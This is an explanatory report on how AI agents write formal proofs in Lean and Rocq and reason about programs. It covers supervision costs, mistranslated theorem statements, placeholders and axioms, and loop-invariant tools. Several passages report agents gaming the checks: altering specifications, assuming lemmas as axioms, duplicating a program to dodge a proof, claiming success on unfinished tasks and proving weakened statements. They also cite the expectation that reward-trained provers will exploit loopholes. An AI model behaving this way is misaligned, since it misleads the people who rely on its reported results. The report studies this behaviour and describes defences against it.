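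The proof linking the theorem to the actual rewriting program took about 15 compiler runs per 100 lines, compared with 11 for the main theorem. It had looked like the easiest part, since it is short and very similar to its CPS counterpart. The agent had copied the whole CPS file and was fixing errors one at a time. Paraskevopoulou suspects this was because the prompt asked for "a similar file" instead of an adaptation, and eventually fixed two commands by hand.

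Paraskevopoulou says success depended on a complete and closely related proof, an expert who could see where the two proofs correspond, and a capable model. In his failed attempt at an informal proof, Pixton had no complete, closely related proof to work from and no checker to reject the bad lemmas. He concluded that he should have kept the one useful observation and ignored the rest.

### What supervision costs

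Two experienced proof engineers judged that working with an agent was slower than some alternatives. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer at the verification company used Claude Code in 2025 to formalize a 2009 paper the engineer had co-written on concurrent programs. The agent drafted a plan, and the engineer acted as "project manager", assigning one stage at a time. Each theorem first got a placeholder proof, then a real one in a later step. About halfway through, the project had 2,535 lines of Lean.

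The agent's first attempt usually went in the right direction and needed another round or two. Fairly often the agent got stuck and repeated itself, especially after a change to a basic definition. In the rarest and most damaging cases, it misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error message, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Undoing this took so long that the engineer thinks the project probably went slower than it would have by hand.

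*Are we formal proofs yet?* (Spiwack, September 2026), a post for the software company Tweag, describes a more extreme division of labour. Spiwack wrote only specifications and a little code, mostly types, for a small SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. Agents wrote nearly all the rest, including the proofs, in Rocq. This was much faster than writing the program and the proofs by hand, but slower than writing the program without proofs.

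Spiwack caused part of the delay by forgetting some of the central specification, which was about 50 lines long, so the agents spent a long time trying to prove something that needed correcting. The agents also altered specifications, assumed lemmas as axioms and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a new version matched the old. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements separate from the proofs, so that changes to them are easy to notice.

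Spiwack was impressed with the agents' repairs. When a small change broke proofs all over the project, the agents fixed them, and they added missing lemmas in other files without being told where. Xu and Odersky found repairs the easiest kind of proof task. But relying on the agents left Spiwack with a weaker understanding of the proofs. One proof file grew past 7,000 lines, and when the agents were slow, Spiwack couldn't tell whether they were lost or the proofs were badly organised.

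### What newer models no longer need

*CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest project so far, translated the verified core of CompCert, a C compiler, from Rocq to Lean between 11 August and 24 September 2026. The original has 149,038 lines and the Lean version 391,963, with 4,908 separate proofs to complete. One expert directed many agents working at once, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and, from 17 September, GPT-6 Astra.

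Wang and colleagues classified all 1,071 substantive messages from the expert. Of these, 951 organised the work, 117 discussed or reviewed technical matters, and 3 gave technical direction. None of the three contained an idea for a proof. Two concerned a component that the proofs do not cover directly, because a verified checker tests its output. In the third, the expert suggested how to repair faulty theorem statements, and the agent corrected the suggestion.

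That works out to about 24 messages a day, close to the 23 a day Paraskevopoulou sent in February. But the compiler project produced about 366 lines per message, compared with 68 for the ANF proof.

| | Galois, 2025 | Xu and Odersky, January 2026 | Paraskevopoulou, February 2026 | Wang and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Agent, from a paper | People | Already in the compiler | Agents, from the Rocq version |
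| Theorem statements | Agent, from a paper | Mostly people | Agent, with corrections | Agents, with other agents reviewing |
| Method | The paper and a plan | People's hints or the agent's choice | The CPS proof | The Rocq proofs |
| Next task | Person | Person | Person | Mostly software, within a person's plan |
| Technical help from a person | Nudges and some fixes | Hints or edits in some tasks | A few arguments and corrections | Three messages |

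Some of the change comes from software around the models. Galois' engineer found the agent noticeably better once it could look up the current goal and the available facts. Paraskevopoulou's agent could not, so Paraskevopoulou sometimes pasted them in. *RAIN* (2026), a Rocq agent that gets this information automatically, proved substantially more theorems than earlier systems. Software can also send prompts like "Carry on please". *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (2026) describes how agents formalized a textbook in March and April. A script repeated the prompt whenever the agent finished or stalled, and a person stepped in only occasionally.

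Help with carrying out a known method also seems less necessary. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent rewrote the proofs of a cryptographic library without hints, against specifications it could not change. The agent's version had 27,993 lines, compared with 33,502 in the human version. But all 813 human lemmas have counterparts in the agent's version, so the agent probably received the lemma statements, which would have shown it how humans had divided the work.

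CompCert4Lean had even more material to work from, since every theorem came with a complete Rocq proof. It therefore met Paraskevopoulou's first condition about as well as any project could, but it provides less evidence about proofs that have no example to follow. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) is closer to that case. Its agent turned a new informal proof into about 19,000 lines of Lean in 80 hours, while a mathematician pointed out errors and difficult places, much as one would for a graduate student. This guidance mostly sped the agent up and did not change its strategy.

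The message counts also leave out a lot of human direction. The expert's plan divided the compiler into 166 units, gave each definition a single owner and fixed the reviewed statements before most of the proof work began. Software then rejected any proof that changed a statement or used a forbidden axiom. The first audit found 1,091 theorem statements that the translation had reduced to "True", and review and repair used about 59% of all the tokens. When the expert stopped the automatic stage, 471 proofs were unfinished. The expert then guided agents through them file by file, restarting long sessions and allowing more time. Wang and colleagues warn that the message shares don't measure working hours, reading or thinking, and that a rare message can still be decisive.

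Newer models have done less to replace people in deciding what is worth proving. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an agent produced theorems about a component of language models from a single prompt. People then chose which theorems to keep and checked that the Lean statements matched the intended claims. They also thought to ask for an explicit counterexample to a related claim, which the agent had not produced on its own but found after a one-line request.

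### The projects that go unreported

Nearly all of these accounts come from specialists who completed their projects. Projects that stall permanently rarely become papers, so the 87% in Xu and Odersky's table is a success rate within a project that succeeded. The stalled 1,200-line proof was reported only because a second attempt worked.

There is a little evidence about less experienced users. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, asked seven people to each formalize six short proofs in Lean, three with AI tools and three without. Access to the tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points (margin of error 10 to 50) and made no clear difference to how long the work took. Five participants did most of the formalizing themselves. One, who had limited experience of Lean and mathematics, left most of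 it to AI and got one of the six problems right. The study took place before agents like Claude Code were in common use, so that participant's tools could not have spent hours working through Lean's error messages.

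## What a proof assistant catches and what it misses

Formal proofs used to take far more work than written ones. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook quotes a rule of thumb from 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a forty-hour week. A Lean proof must include every small step that a textbook leaves out, so a proof that is tedious on paper is even more tedious in Lean. Agents have changed this because they can keep revising a draft for as long as someone pays for the computing.

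### Drafts and error messages

The model starts with a file that contains the definitions, the theorem and a draft proof. Lean runs the draft's tactics in order. If a tactic fails or leaves part of the goal unproved, Lean returns a message with the line number, the facts available there and what remains to be proved. The model revises the file and submits it again. Once the tactics have built a complete proof, Lean's kernel checks it.

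Cook tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, pasting the messages back by hand. The task was to prove the formulas that turn a quaternion (four numbers that describe a rotation) into a rotation matrix. The proof compiled after four rounds. A reader had told Cook that one formula on the web page had a typo. Claude detected that this formula conflicted with the program further down the page and proved the corrected version.

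Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-ProofBench*, sorted the errors in failed drafts into four classes. Their 200 theorems come from mathematical analysis, the study of limits and integrals, half from undergraduate textbooks and half from doctoral qualifying exams. All four classes could occur in a proof about the simplifier:

- The draft cites a library lemma that does not exist. Mathlib has a lemma called `mul_zero`, which states that any number times zero is zero. A model might cite `times_zero` instead, or leave off the prefix that Lean needs to find a real lemma. Pu and colleagues call these Mathlib hallucinations.
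- The draft uses an expression of the wrong type. In analysis, models most often confuse the real numbers with a type that also includes infinity, which Mathlib uses for areas and other measures. In the simplifier proof, a model might apply `mul_zero` to the result of a program, which is either a number or "stop".
- The proof is incomplete. Often the model expected an automatic tactic to do too much, such as using one for linear inequalities on a nonlinear one. Sometimes it wrote `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.
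- The text is not valid Lean.

Invented names and incomplete proofs were the most common errors. In samples of failed proofs, they accounted for 80 of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B's failures on the undergraduate theorems and 78 on the doctoral ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 80 of its sampled doctoral proofs incomplete. Three of the four classes of error stop the file from compiling. The fourth, `sorry`, lets it compile but normally triggers a warning.

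These errors kept the scores very low. GPT-5.5, the best model, proved 16% of the undergraduate theorems and 5% of the doctoral ones with eight tries at each. On the undergraduate set, a single try succeeded 6.5% of the time. If all the theorems were equally hard and the tries independent, GPT-5.5 would have proved about 42% of them in eight tries, so it must have proved the same few theorems repeatedly.

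Pu and colleagues also had three models write one informal proof of each theorem, with GPT-5.5 as the grader.

| Model | Undergraduate, informal | Undergraduate, Lean, 32 tries | Doctoral, informal | Doctoral, Lean, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 1% | 75% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 7% | 66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66% | 1% | 42% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 sometimes passes wrong proofs, so the informal scores are probably too high, but not by enough to explain a gap this large. A draft's failure to compile is therefore weak evidence that its argument is wrong. The models also wrote each draft separately and could not respond to Lean's messages. On Vals AI's ProofBench, where they could, the best models reached 100%.

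### What the kernel guarantees

A proof assistant's kernel accepts no wrong proofs, so the residual error rate is zero however many of the model's drafts are wrong. If only one draft in a thousand is valid, the user needs about a thousand drafts, but the one that passes is as sound as an expert's proof. The length of the proof doesn't matter either, because the kernel applies the same rules to step 10,000 as to step 1. The kernel is a small program that people can audit, and its verdict does not depend on who wrote the proof. *Visored* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this design the de Bruijn criterion.

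This guarantee covers only the formal statement. If an agent keeps retrying a lemma it can't prove, Lean will accept a proof only if the formal statement is easier than the intended one, a definition makes the statement true by accident, the draft assumes what it should prove, or the software has a bug. Each retry is another chance to hit on one of these flaws. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, expect models trained on whether Lean accepts their proofs to find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward.

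### A definition that makes the false case true

In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input, so Lean and its library Mathlib assign values where an operation would normally be undefined. Dividing by zero gives 0, the square root of −1 is 0 in the real numbers, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. These conventions remove the need for many side conditions, but anyone who forgets them can easily misstate a theorem.

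Here is a careless definition of what a program in the simplifier's little language computes, where `s` holds the values of the variables and ℚ is the type of fractions:

```
def value (s : String → ℚ) : Expr → ℚ
  | .num n   => n
  | .var x   => s x
  | .add e f => value s e + value s f
  | .mul e f => value s e * value s f
  | .div e f => value s e / value s f
```

Every line looks right. But the first line promises that every expression has a fraction as its value, so in this version of the language nothing ever stops. When x is 0, 1 ÷ x is simply 0. In the e × 0 case of the proof, the screen now shows this:

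```
⊢ value s e * 0 = 0
```

The kernel correctly accepts the theorem that the simplifier preserves meaning, since `mul_zero` closes the goal and the other cases also go through. But the theorem holds for a language in which division by zero returns 0, while the real language crashes when a program divides by zero.

The mistake is to give a crashing program any value, so choosing a different default for division by zero would not help. If Mathlib set 1/0 to 17, the case would still be provable, because 17 × 0 is 0. Since Mathlib actually sets division by zero to 0, someone could even add a rule that turns e ÷ 0 into 0 and prove it correct.

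The fix is to let `value` return either a number or "stop", and to return "stop" whenever a divisor evaluates to 0. The proof of the e × 0 case then reaches the unprovable goal `stop = 0` again.

Lean gives no warning about the careless version. One way to detect it is to have Lean compute 1 ÷ 0 and compare the result with what the real language does. Another is to try to prove something that should be false, such as "1 ÷ 0 has the value 0". If the proof succeeds, the definition is suspect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a program that flags any division unless it can show that the divisor is nonzero. Visored rejects 1/x unless x ≠ 0 follows from what is already known, so it would reject the careless definition at its last line. Visored is a prototype, so far mostly for school-level mathematics.

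The same problem occurs outside division. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives the example of the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, since n = n + 0. But Mathlib's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so theorems about this number can still be proved in Lean.

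### Mistranslated statements

Even with good definitions, a formal theorem may differ from the one someone meant to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited 13 versions of five well-known collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, counting copies. Their programs raised 4,833 warnings and certified the defect in 398 cases, for instance by finding a counterexample to the supposed theorem.

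One problem concerned the smallest period N of a repeating sequence. The translator wrote this as "no number smaller than N is a period". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 is always a period. The assumptions therefore contradict each other. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a model can prove such a statement in one line without solving the intended problem.

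Defects like this inflate scores, while defects that make a statement unprovable lower them. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 of them and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2, up from 0 for both models.

Weak statements have also caused confusion outside benchmarks. Harmonic's system Aristotle resolved Paul Erdős's problem 124 with a trivial proof. The formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős intended, and nobody had noticed until then.

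Three studies from the second half of 2026 measured how often models mistranslate statements or miss a mistranslation. In *MechGeo* (2026), which covers Euclidean geometry, three experts read 200 Lean statements by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged 157 of them faithful. A program then found counterexamples to 22 of those 157, where the experts had overlooked degenerate figures and mistakes in the order of points. So at most 135 of the 200 statements (about 68%) were faithful, and about one in seven of those the experts approved was wrong.

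*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) checks translations into Lean without a judge. If a problem has one right answer but Lean accepts proofs of both "the answer is 7" and "the answer is 12", the translation must be wrong. Among statements written by freely downloadable translation models, 46% had at least one provable answer, and 5.4% had two. So at least 12% of the statements that yielded a proof were mistranslated, and the test misses translations that are wrong in other ways. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra then reviewed the 225 or so flagged statements without being told why they were suspect. Both approved 17 of them, then reversed their verdicts when told that two answers had been proved.

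For *LeanReviewBench* (2026), Qiu, Shen and colleagues collected 197 statements from the histories of 18 Lean projects, 110 of which did not match their source. They looked for places where someone had later made a correction, so this proportion is not an error rate for Lean projects. The most common fault, in 48 cases, concerned the conditions under which a theorem applies. One theorem about sums of random steps required each step to be known just before it happens and to average zero given what is known at that point. A step that meets both conditions is always zero, so the theorem covered only processes that never move.

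GPT-6.1 Sol, the best reviewer, classified 82.7% of the statements correctly and missed about 19% of the mismatches. A prompt that required a structured comparison cut the misses to 7%, but then 28% of the statements it flagged were not mismatches. GPT-6 Astra proposed the reference labels, and a person settled the cases it was unsure about, so the score partly measures agreement between two OpenAI models.

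Review by models missed fatal errors in one large project. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. According to Bastounis and colleagues, other models had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Lean users then examined the translations. Jack McCarthy looked at one book, 56% of which Meta counted as formalized, and could not find a single statement without a fatal error.

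A person who checks a theorem can skip its proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the theorem takes one line of ordinary arithmetic. Most theorems depend on more definitions than Fermat's does. The main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion rests on 227 definitions and results, from which a program selected 14 for a person to read. The reader should also translate the Lean text back into ordinary mathematics, as three experts did for every theorem in MA-ProofBench.

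A faithful translation sometimes has to depart from a problem's literal wording. One MA-ProofBench problem is to prove that a closed convex set contains a point nearest to any given point. This is false for the empty set, which is closed and convex, so Pu and colleagues added the condition that the set is nonempty.

### Agents that change the statement

An agent can also weaken a correct statement. *QED* lists the ways models altered problems while writing informal proofs: changing a quantifier (such as "for all" to "for some"), strengthening an assumption, weakening the conclusion, or proving a special case and presenting it as the whole theorem. This has also happened in formal projects. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that agents sometimes produced a proof that compiled but established only a weaker theorem, and other agents or human reviewers had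 to catch the problem.

Changes to the statement are easier to prevent than bad translations, because a program can compare the statement before and after the agent's work. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes checks that its developers added because agents sometimes tried to report success on unfinished tasks. The checks confirm that everything above the proof is unchanged, and they forbid new imports, since an imported file could redefine a word that the statement uses. Large projects often have people settle the statements in advance for the same reason.

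### Placeholders, axioms and bugs

Cook also asked Claude to prove a general version of partial fractions, the school method that splits 5/6 into 1/2 + 1/3, and this time gave it no help except error messages. The eleventh version compiled, but with `sorry` in five places.

One of these five `sorry`s can never be filled, because it sits in a false lemma, which the main proof uses. The lemma is that, for any prime p and exponent n, any number a can be written as a′ + q × pⁿ, where a′ and p have no common factor. With a = 2, p = 2 and n = 1, that would require an odd number a′ and a whole number q with 2 = a′ + 2q, which is impossible.

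An added axiom has the same effect as `sorry` but doesn't make the proof look unfinished. Half of the 398 certified defects in the audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues were axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. Both problems are easy to detect. Lean's command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including any `sorry` in its lemmas, and the user can compare the output with a short list of standard axioms.

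When a tedious proof comes down to thousands of small cases, Lean can test them by computation. The tactic `decide` has the kernel check this computation, which can be slow, so it is tempting to use `native_decide` instead. That tactic compiles the test into an ordinary program, runs it and accepts the answer. A compiler bug can then produce a false theorem, and known bugs have led to proofs of `False`, from which every other statement follows. `#print axioms` also reveals the use of `native_decide`, which relies on an extra axiom.

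Bugs in the software around the kernel are harder to spot. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the tactic `apply?`, which searches the library for a lemma that fits the goal, could leave a step unfinished without triggering the usual warning. The file then seemed to compile although the kernel had never accepted the theorem. At least three proofs that DeepSeek claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) argues that evaluations should audit proofs at the kernel level instead of relying only on the compiler's message. The checks in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* include recompiling the finished file by itself in a clean directory.

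### When the Lean proof is a different proof

If the statement is right, the axioms are standard and the software works, then the theorem is true, but the written proof that the model started from may still be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues show this with a school-level example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0, the expression equals 1, but the faulty version gives −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, Astra instead returned a correct proof using the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

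The loop ends when Lean accepts any proof of the theorem, so if the written argument is wrong, it can end only with a different argument.

LeanSide, a teaching tool, is designed to avoid such repairs. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested it in a university linear algebra course. A student writes a proof in ordinary language, and models translate each step into a Lean statement, try to prove it, and turn the result into feedback. The prompt instructs the models to preserve the student's mistakes.

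In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, of which 56 were fully correct, 57 contained a wrong step, and 24 were sound but unfinished. LeanSide passed hardly any of the bad ones, but it also rejected more than a quarter of the correct proofs, reporting an error in 11 and marking another 4 as incomplete.

In those cases, the kernel never received a valid proof to check. LeanSide uses fast models so that students don't have to wait, and these sometimes failed to prove a true step, especially if the student had taken an unusual route. Students also left out things that a human reader would assume. If a student wrote P = UΣV without saying that the letters were matrices, the models might treat them as ordinary numbers. Among correct steps that were translated faithfully, LeanSide rejected 40 of 1,020, or 4%. The average proof had more than eight steps, so the chance that at least one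 correct step in a proof would be rejected was higher.

The model translated 98% of the correct steps faithfully, but it turned 22 of the 117 wrong steps (19%) into something the student had not written. In 12 of these cases, the student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose, which left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. Lean rejects a statement that multiplies such matrices, so the model kept revising until the statement compiled, which corrected the mistake. The translation is therefore least reliable on wrong steps, where students most need it to be accurate. LeanSide does show students its translation of each step, and their judgements of the unfaithful translations agreed with the experts' 83% of the time.

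### The Navier–Stokes mismatch

The best-known case of a formal proof that departs from the written one is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026), a 166-page paper released on 8 September with a Lean formalization, concludes that they can. According to OpenAI, as quoted by the blogger Willison, the agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to formalize and verify it. Using the 2005 rule of thumb and a guess that research papers are 20 times harder than textbooks, Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalize the paper.

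On 6 October, Bastounis and colleagues, the team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, published a comparison of the paper and the Lean code. They found that the code does not formalize the paper's argument, and documented two places where the two differ.

The first is Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation that reverses a derivative. The paper bounds the result and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5. Both proofs break the input into waves and sum the contributions of all frequencies k. The paper uses the fact that the sum of 1/(1 + |k|)³ over a two-dimensional grid is finite. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with fourth powers, which requires one more derivative.

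The second is a bound on the effect of pressure, from the part of the paper showing that two solutions must coincide. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far apart the solutions are. The Lean version brings in another, based on the gradient of the difference, and neither bound is easy to derive from the other. The paper's proof cites a known theorem about Riesz transforms, which recover pressure from velocity, but the Lean proof doesn't use that theorem.

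The mismatch does not cast doubt on the answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. Lean checked a complete proof of the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is therefore correct. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

The mismatch affects the paper, which has to stand on its own like any other informal proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it contains an error, only that checking the Lean proof would not have revealed one. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the written proof is correct but have found it very hard to learn from. Anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere must either check the paper's proof by hand or make do with the Lean version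 and its extra derivative. Someone who only needs to know that a routine lemma is true can rely on the Lean proof alone.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide for every mathematical text whether a faithful translation exists, even if it could solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Their argument uses texts that mention "the smallest number such that …" when it may be impossible to determine whether such a number exists. This rules out a translator that is right about every conceivable text, but it does not measure how often translators make errors in ordinary lemmas. In those, the author can usually prove that the objects exist, and a translator could always ask for that proof.

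When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to compare the paper with the code at the two places that worried them, it found each discrepancy in just over three minutes, though confirming the results by hand was slow and delicate. *Unit* (2026), which describes a new proof checker, suggests making this comparison routine by writing formal proofs whose lemmas match the steps of a detailed informal proof one by one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) points to the usual prompts, which ask only for Lean code that compiles. Models might translate more faithfully if their training rewarded them for keeping an argument's gaps and errors.

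## Tracing and verifying computer programs

Following a program by hand is a lot like writing a tedious proof. The reader goes line by line, working out the new value of each variable and carrying the values to the next line. Proving that a program is correct means doing this for all possible inputs at once.

### Following the values

This short Python loop, lightly condensed from a contest solution, reads a string `S` of 0s and 1s:

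```
cnt0 = cnt1 = ans = 0
for ch in S:
    if ch == '0':
        dp0, dp1 = 1, cnt0 + cnt1
    else:
        dp0, dp1 = cnt1, cnt0 + 1
    ans += dp1
    cnt0, cnt1 = dp0, dp1
print(ans)
```

For the input 00110, the variables have these values after each pass through the loop:

| Character read | cnt0 | cnt1 | ans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
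| 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

The program prints 9. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) paired this input with a 1,002-character one, "01" repeated 501 times. They built 400 such pairs from 371 Python and C++ programs and asked models to predict the output without running code. For the longer input, they also asked for the values of some variables partway through a loop and just after it. The table gives the share of correct answers.

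| Model | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93% | 77% | 66% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92% | 71% | 53% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% | 65% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82% | 44% | 17% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46% | 33% | 8% | 12% |

The best model's error rate on the output rose from 7% to 23% with the longer input, although the code was identical. Length may not be the main reason, since a different input also changes the size of the numbers and the branches the program takes. In the Python programs that Chen and colleagues analysed, doubling the steps raised the odds of an error by only about 5%, which could be chance. If errors simply compounded, they would have roughly doubled.

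One likely explanation is that models don't always trace. In the contest program, `ans` is m × (m + 1) after m repetitions of "01", so the output for the long input takes one multiplication, 501 × 502 = 251,502, instead of 1,002 passes. A model that sees this pattern, or recognises the contest problem, can give the right output without knowing the intermediate values. This would also help explain why models did worse on those values, though a question about several variables gives them more chances to make a mistake.

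Shortcuts like this are harder to find in ordinary software. Of 120 questions about one routine from NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, GPT-5.6 Sol got six right and the other models got none right.

A programmer who needs the output for one input should run the program. Reasoning about code is more useful for questions about all possible inputs, such as whether any input can cause a crash.

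### Whether a line can be reached

Suppose an online shop sells goods in boxes of twelve, and its program starts in the function `handle`:

```
def handle(quantity, total):
    if quantity < 12:
        return "order too small"
    return invoice(quantity, total)

def invoice(quantity, total):
    boxes = quantity // 12
    return summary(boxes, total)

def summary(boxes, total):
    return "Price per box: " + str(price_per_box(boxes, total))

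def price_per_box(boxes, total):
    return total / boxes
```

The last line crashes if `boxes` is 0. Working backwards, `summary` passes `boxes` along unchanged, and `invoice` computes it by dividing the quantity by 12 and rounding down. An order for five items gives 0 boxes, so the crash looks reachable. But `handle` has already turned that order away. To reach the crash from the start of the program, an order would have to satisfy three conditions at once:

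- quantity ≥ 12, to get past the check
- boxes = quantity // 12
- boxes = 0, which means a quantity from 0 to 11

No number both passes the check and causes the crash, so the crash can't happen. It becomes possible if someone lowers the minimum order to six, even without changing the function that crashes, or if another part of the program calls `invoice` directly, without the check.

The programmer who praised GPT‑5.5 Pro in May 2026 had found earlier models unreliable on long paths of this kind. Published measurements also show that longer programs are harder for models. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* reports how often a model made errors on programs that violate a stated property, before and after training on records of how bugs arise.

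| Program length | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 lines | 19% | 8% |
| 101–200 lines | 70% | 43% |

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) reports that accuracy changed much less with length on programs that satisfy the property than on programs that violate it. Longer programs therefore mostly made the model worse at noticing violations, so anyone relying on it would wrongly believe that many long programs are safe.

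*LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) found a similar decline when models had to judge whether a program ever finishes. GPT-5 was the best model at every length. Renaming functions and variables made no difference, so the models were probably not guessing from the names. In *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025), a model received a path through a Python program and had to write a test that follows it. The best models succeeded on more than 65% of the paths. Models from late 2026 are newer than all of these and probably have lower error rates.

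A model can also leave the final decision to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) describes a system that works through the chain of calls one function at a time. The model collects the conditions for staying on the path and translates them for the solver Z3. Given the three conditions from the shop, Z3 would report that no quantity satisfies them. If the model left out the check in `handle`, Z3 would correctly find a solution, such as a quantity of five, and the system would report a bug that doesn't exist.

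### Loop invariants

A loop can run any number of times, so a proof can't check each pass separately. It uses a loop invariant instead, a fact that is true before the loop starts and is still true after every pass. Finding an invariant often takes a little thought, but checking it is routine.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a C program in which `a` starts at 0 and `j` counts from 1 to `m`. Each pass either adds 1 to `a` or subtracts 1, unpredictably. The task is to prove that `a` ends up between −m and m. Two invariants are enough: `a` is always between −(j − 1) and j − 1, and `j` is never more than m + 1. The proof has three parts:

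- Before the loop, `a` is 0 and `j` is 1, so both facts hold.
- If they hold before a pass, they hold after it, because `a` moves by 1 and `j` grows by 1.
- The loop stops when `j` exceeds `m`. Since `j` is at most m + 1, it must equal m + 1, so `a` is between −m and m.

OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed the right range for `a` but left out the upper limit on `j`. The checker, Frama-C, accepted the first two parts and rejected the third. When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the range for `a` with the conclusion itself, that `a` is between −m and m. That doesn't work as an invariant, because it doesn't rule out `a` going from m to m + 1 on the next pass.

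Their tool, LORIS, gives more specific feedback. It prompts the model for an informal, step-by-step proof of the part that failed. In this case the model wrote that the loop ends with j > m and then substituted j = m + 1. A separate model session translates each step into a logical implication, here "if j > m then j = m + 1", and Z3 checks it. This implication is false, since j could be m + 5. LORIS reports to the model which step failed and that j > m does not imply j = m + 1. The model then added the missing limit, and Frama-C accepted the proof.

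Li and colleagues tested LORIS on 460 C programs with one loop each, with five runs per program. With GPT-4.1, 93.1% of the runs succeeded, compared with about 85% for each of two rival tools, which return a counterexample where LORIS returns the faulty step. LORIS solved 445 programs at least once, and the rivals solved 414 and 409. About 41% of LORIS's successful runs needed feedback. LORIS used about 2,700 output tokens per success, compared with 666 and 406 for the rivals. On 50 harder programs, its success rate was 83%, and the rivals reached 76% and 39%.

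The translation into logic was the weak point. The researchers checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 90 of them (83%) correct. Eight of the ten runs they sampled contained at least one bad translation. There were three main causes:

- A step that only split the problem into cases, such as x > 4 and x ≤ 4, sometimes came out with the overall goal attached to each case, as if the split had already proved it.
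- An update that adds 1 to `x` came out as the equation x = x + 1, which is never true.
- The translation left out a limit on a variable that the informal proof had established earlier, so a sound step looked false.

These mistakes can raise false alarms or hide real errors, but they only waste time. They can't make LORIS accept a wrong invariant, because Frama-C checks the final answer independently. In the LeanSide teaching tool, by contrast, an unfaithful translation could change the verdict a student received.

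Feedback on single steps also can't correct a misunderstanding of the whole program. In one program that LORIS failed to solve, a branch of the loop changes the sign of `y`. The branch runs only if `y > 10w` and `z ≥ 100x`. But `z` always equals `10w` and `y` is never more than `100x`, so `y` would have to be greater than itself for the branch to run. GPT-4.1 still proposed invariants that allowed negative values of `y`. When these failed, it tried to repair the reasoning about negative values instead of checking whether they could occur.

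A correct invariant doesn't necessarily make a program easier to trace. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a correct invariant for each of 12 difficult programs. It got 26 of 36 outputs right, compared with 24 without the invariants. When it also had to explain its reasoning, it got 24 right with or without them.

### Writing the program and its proof

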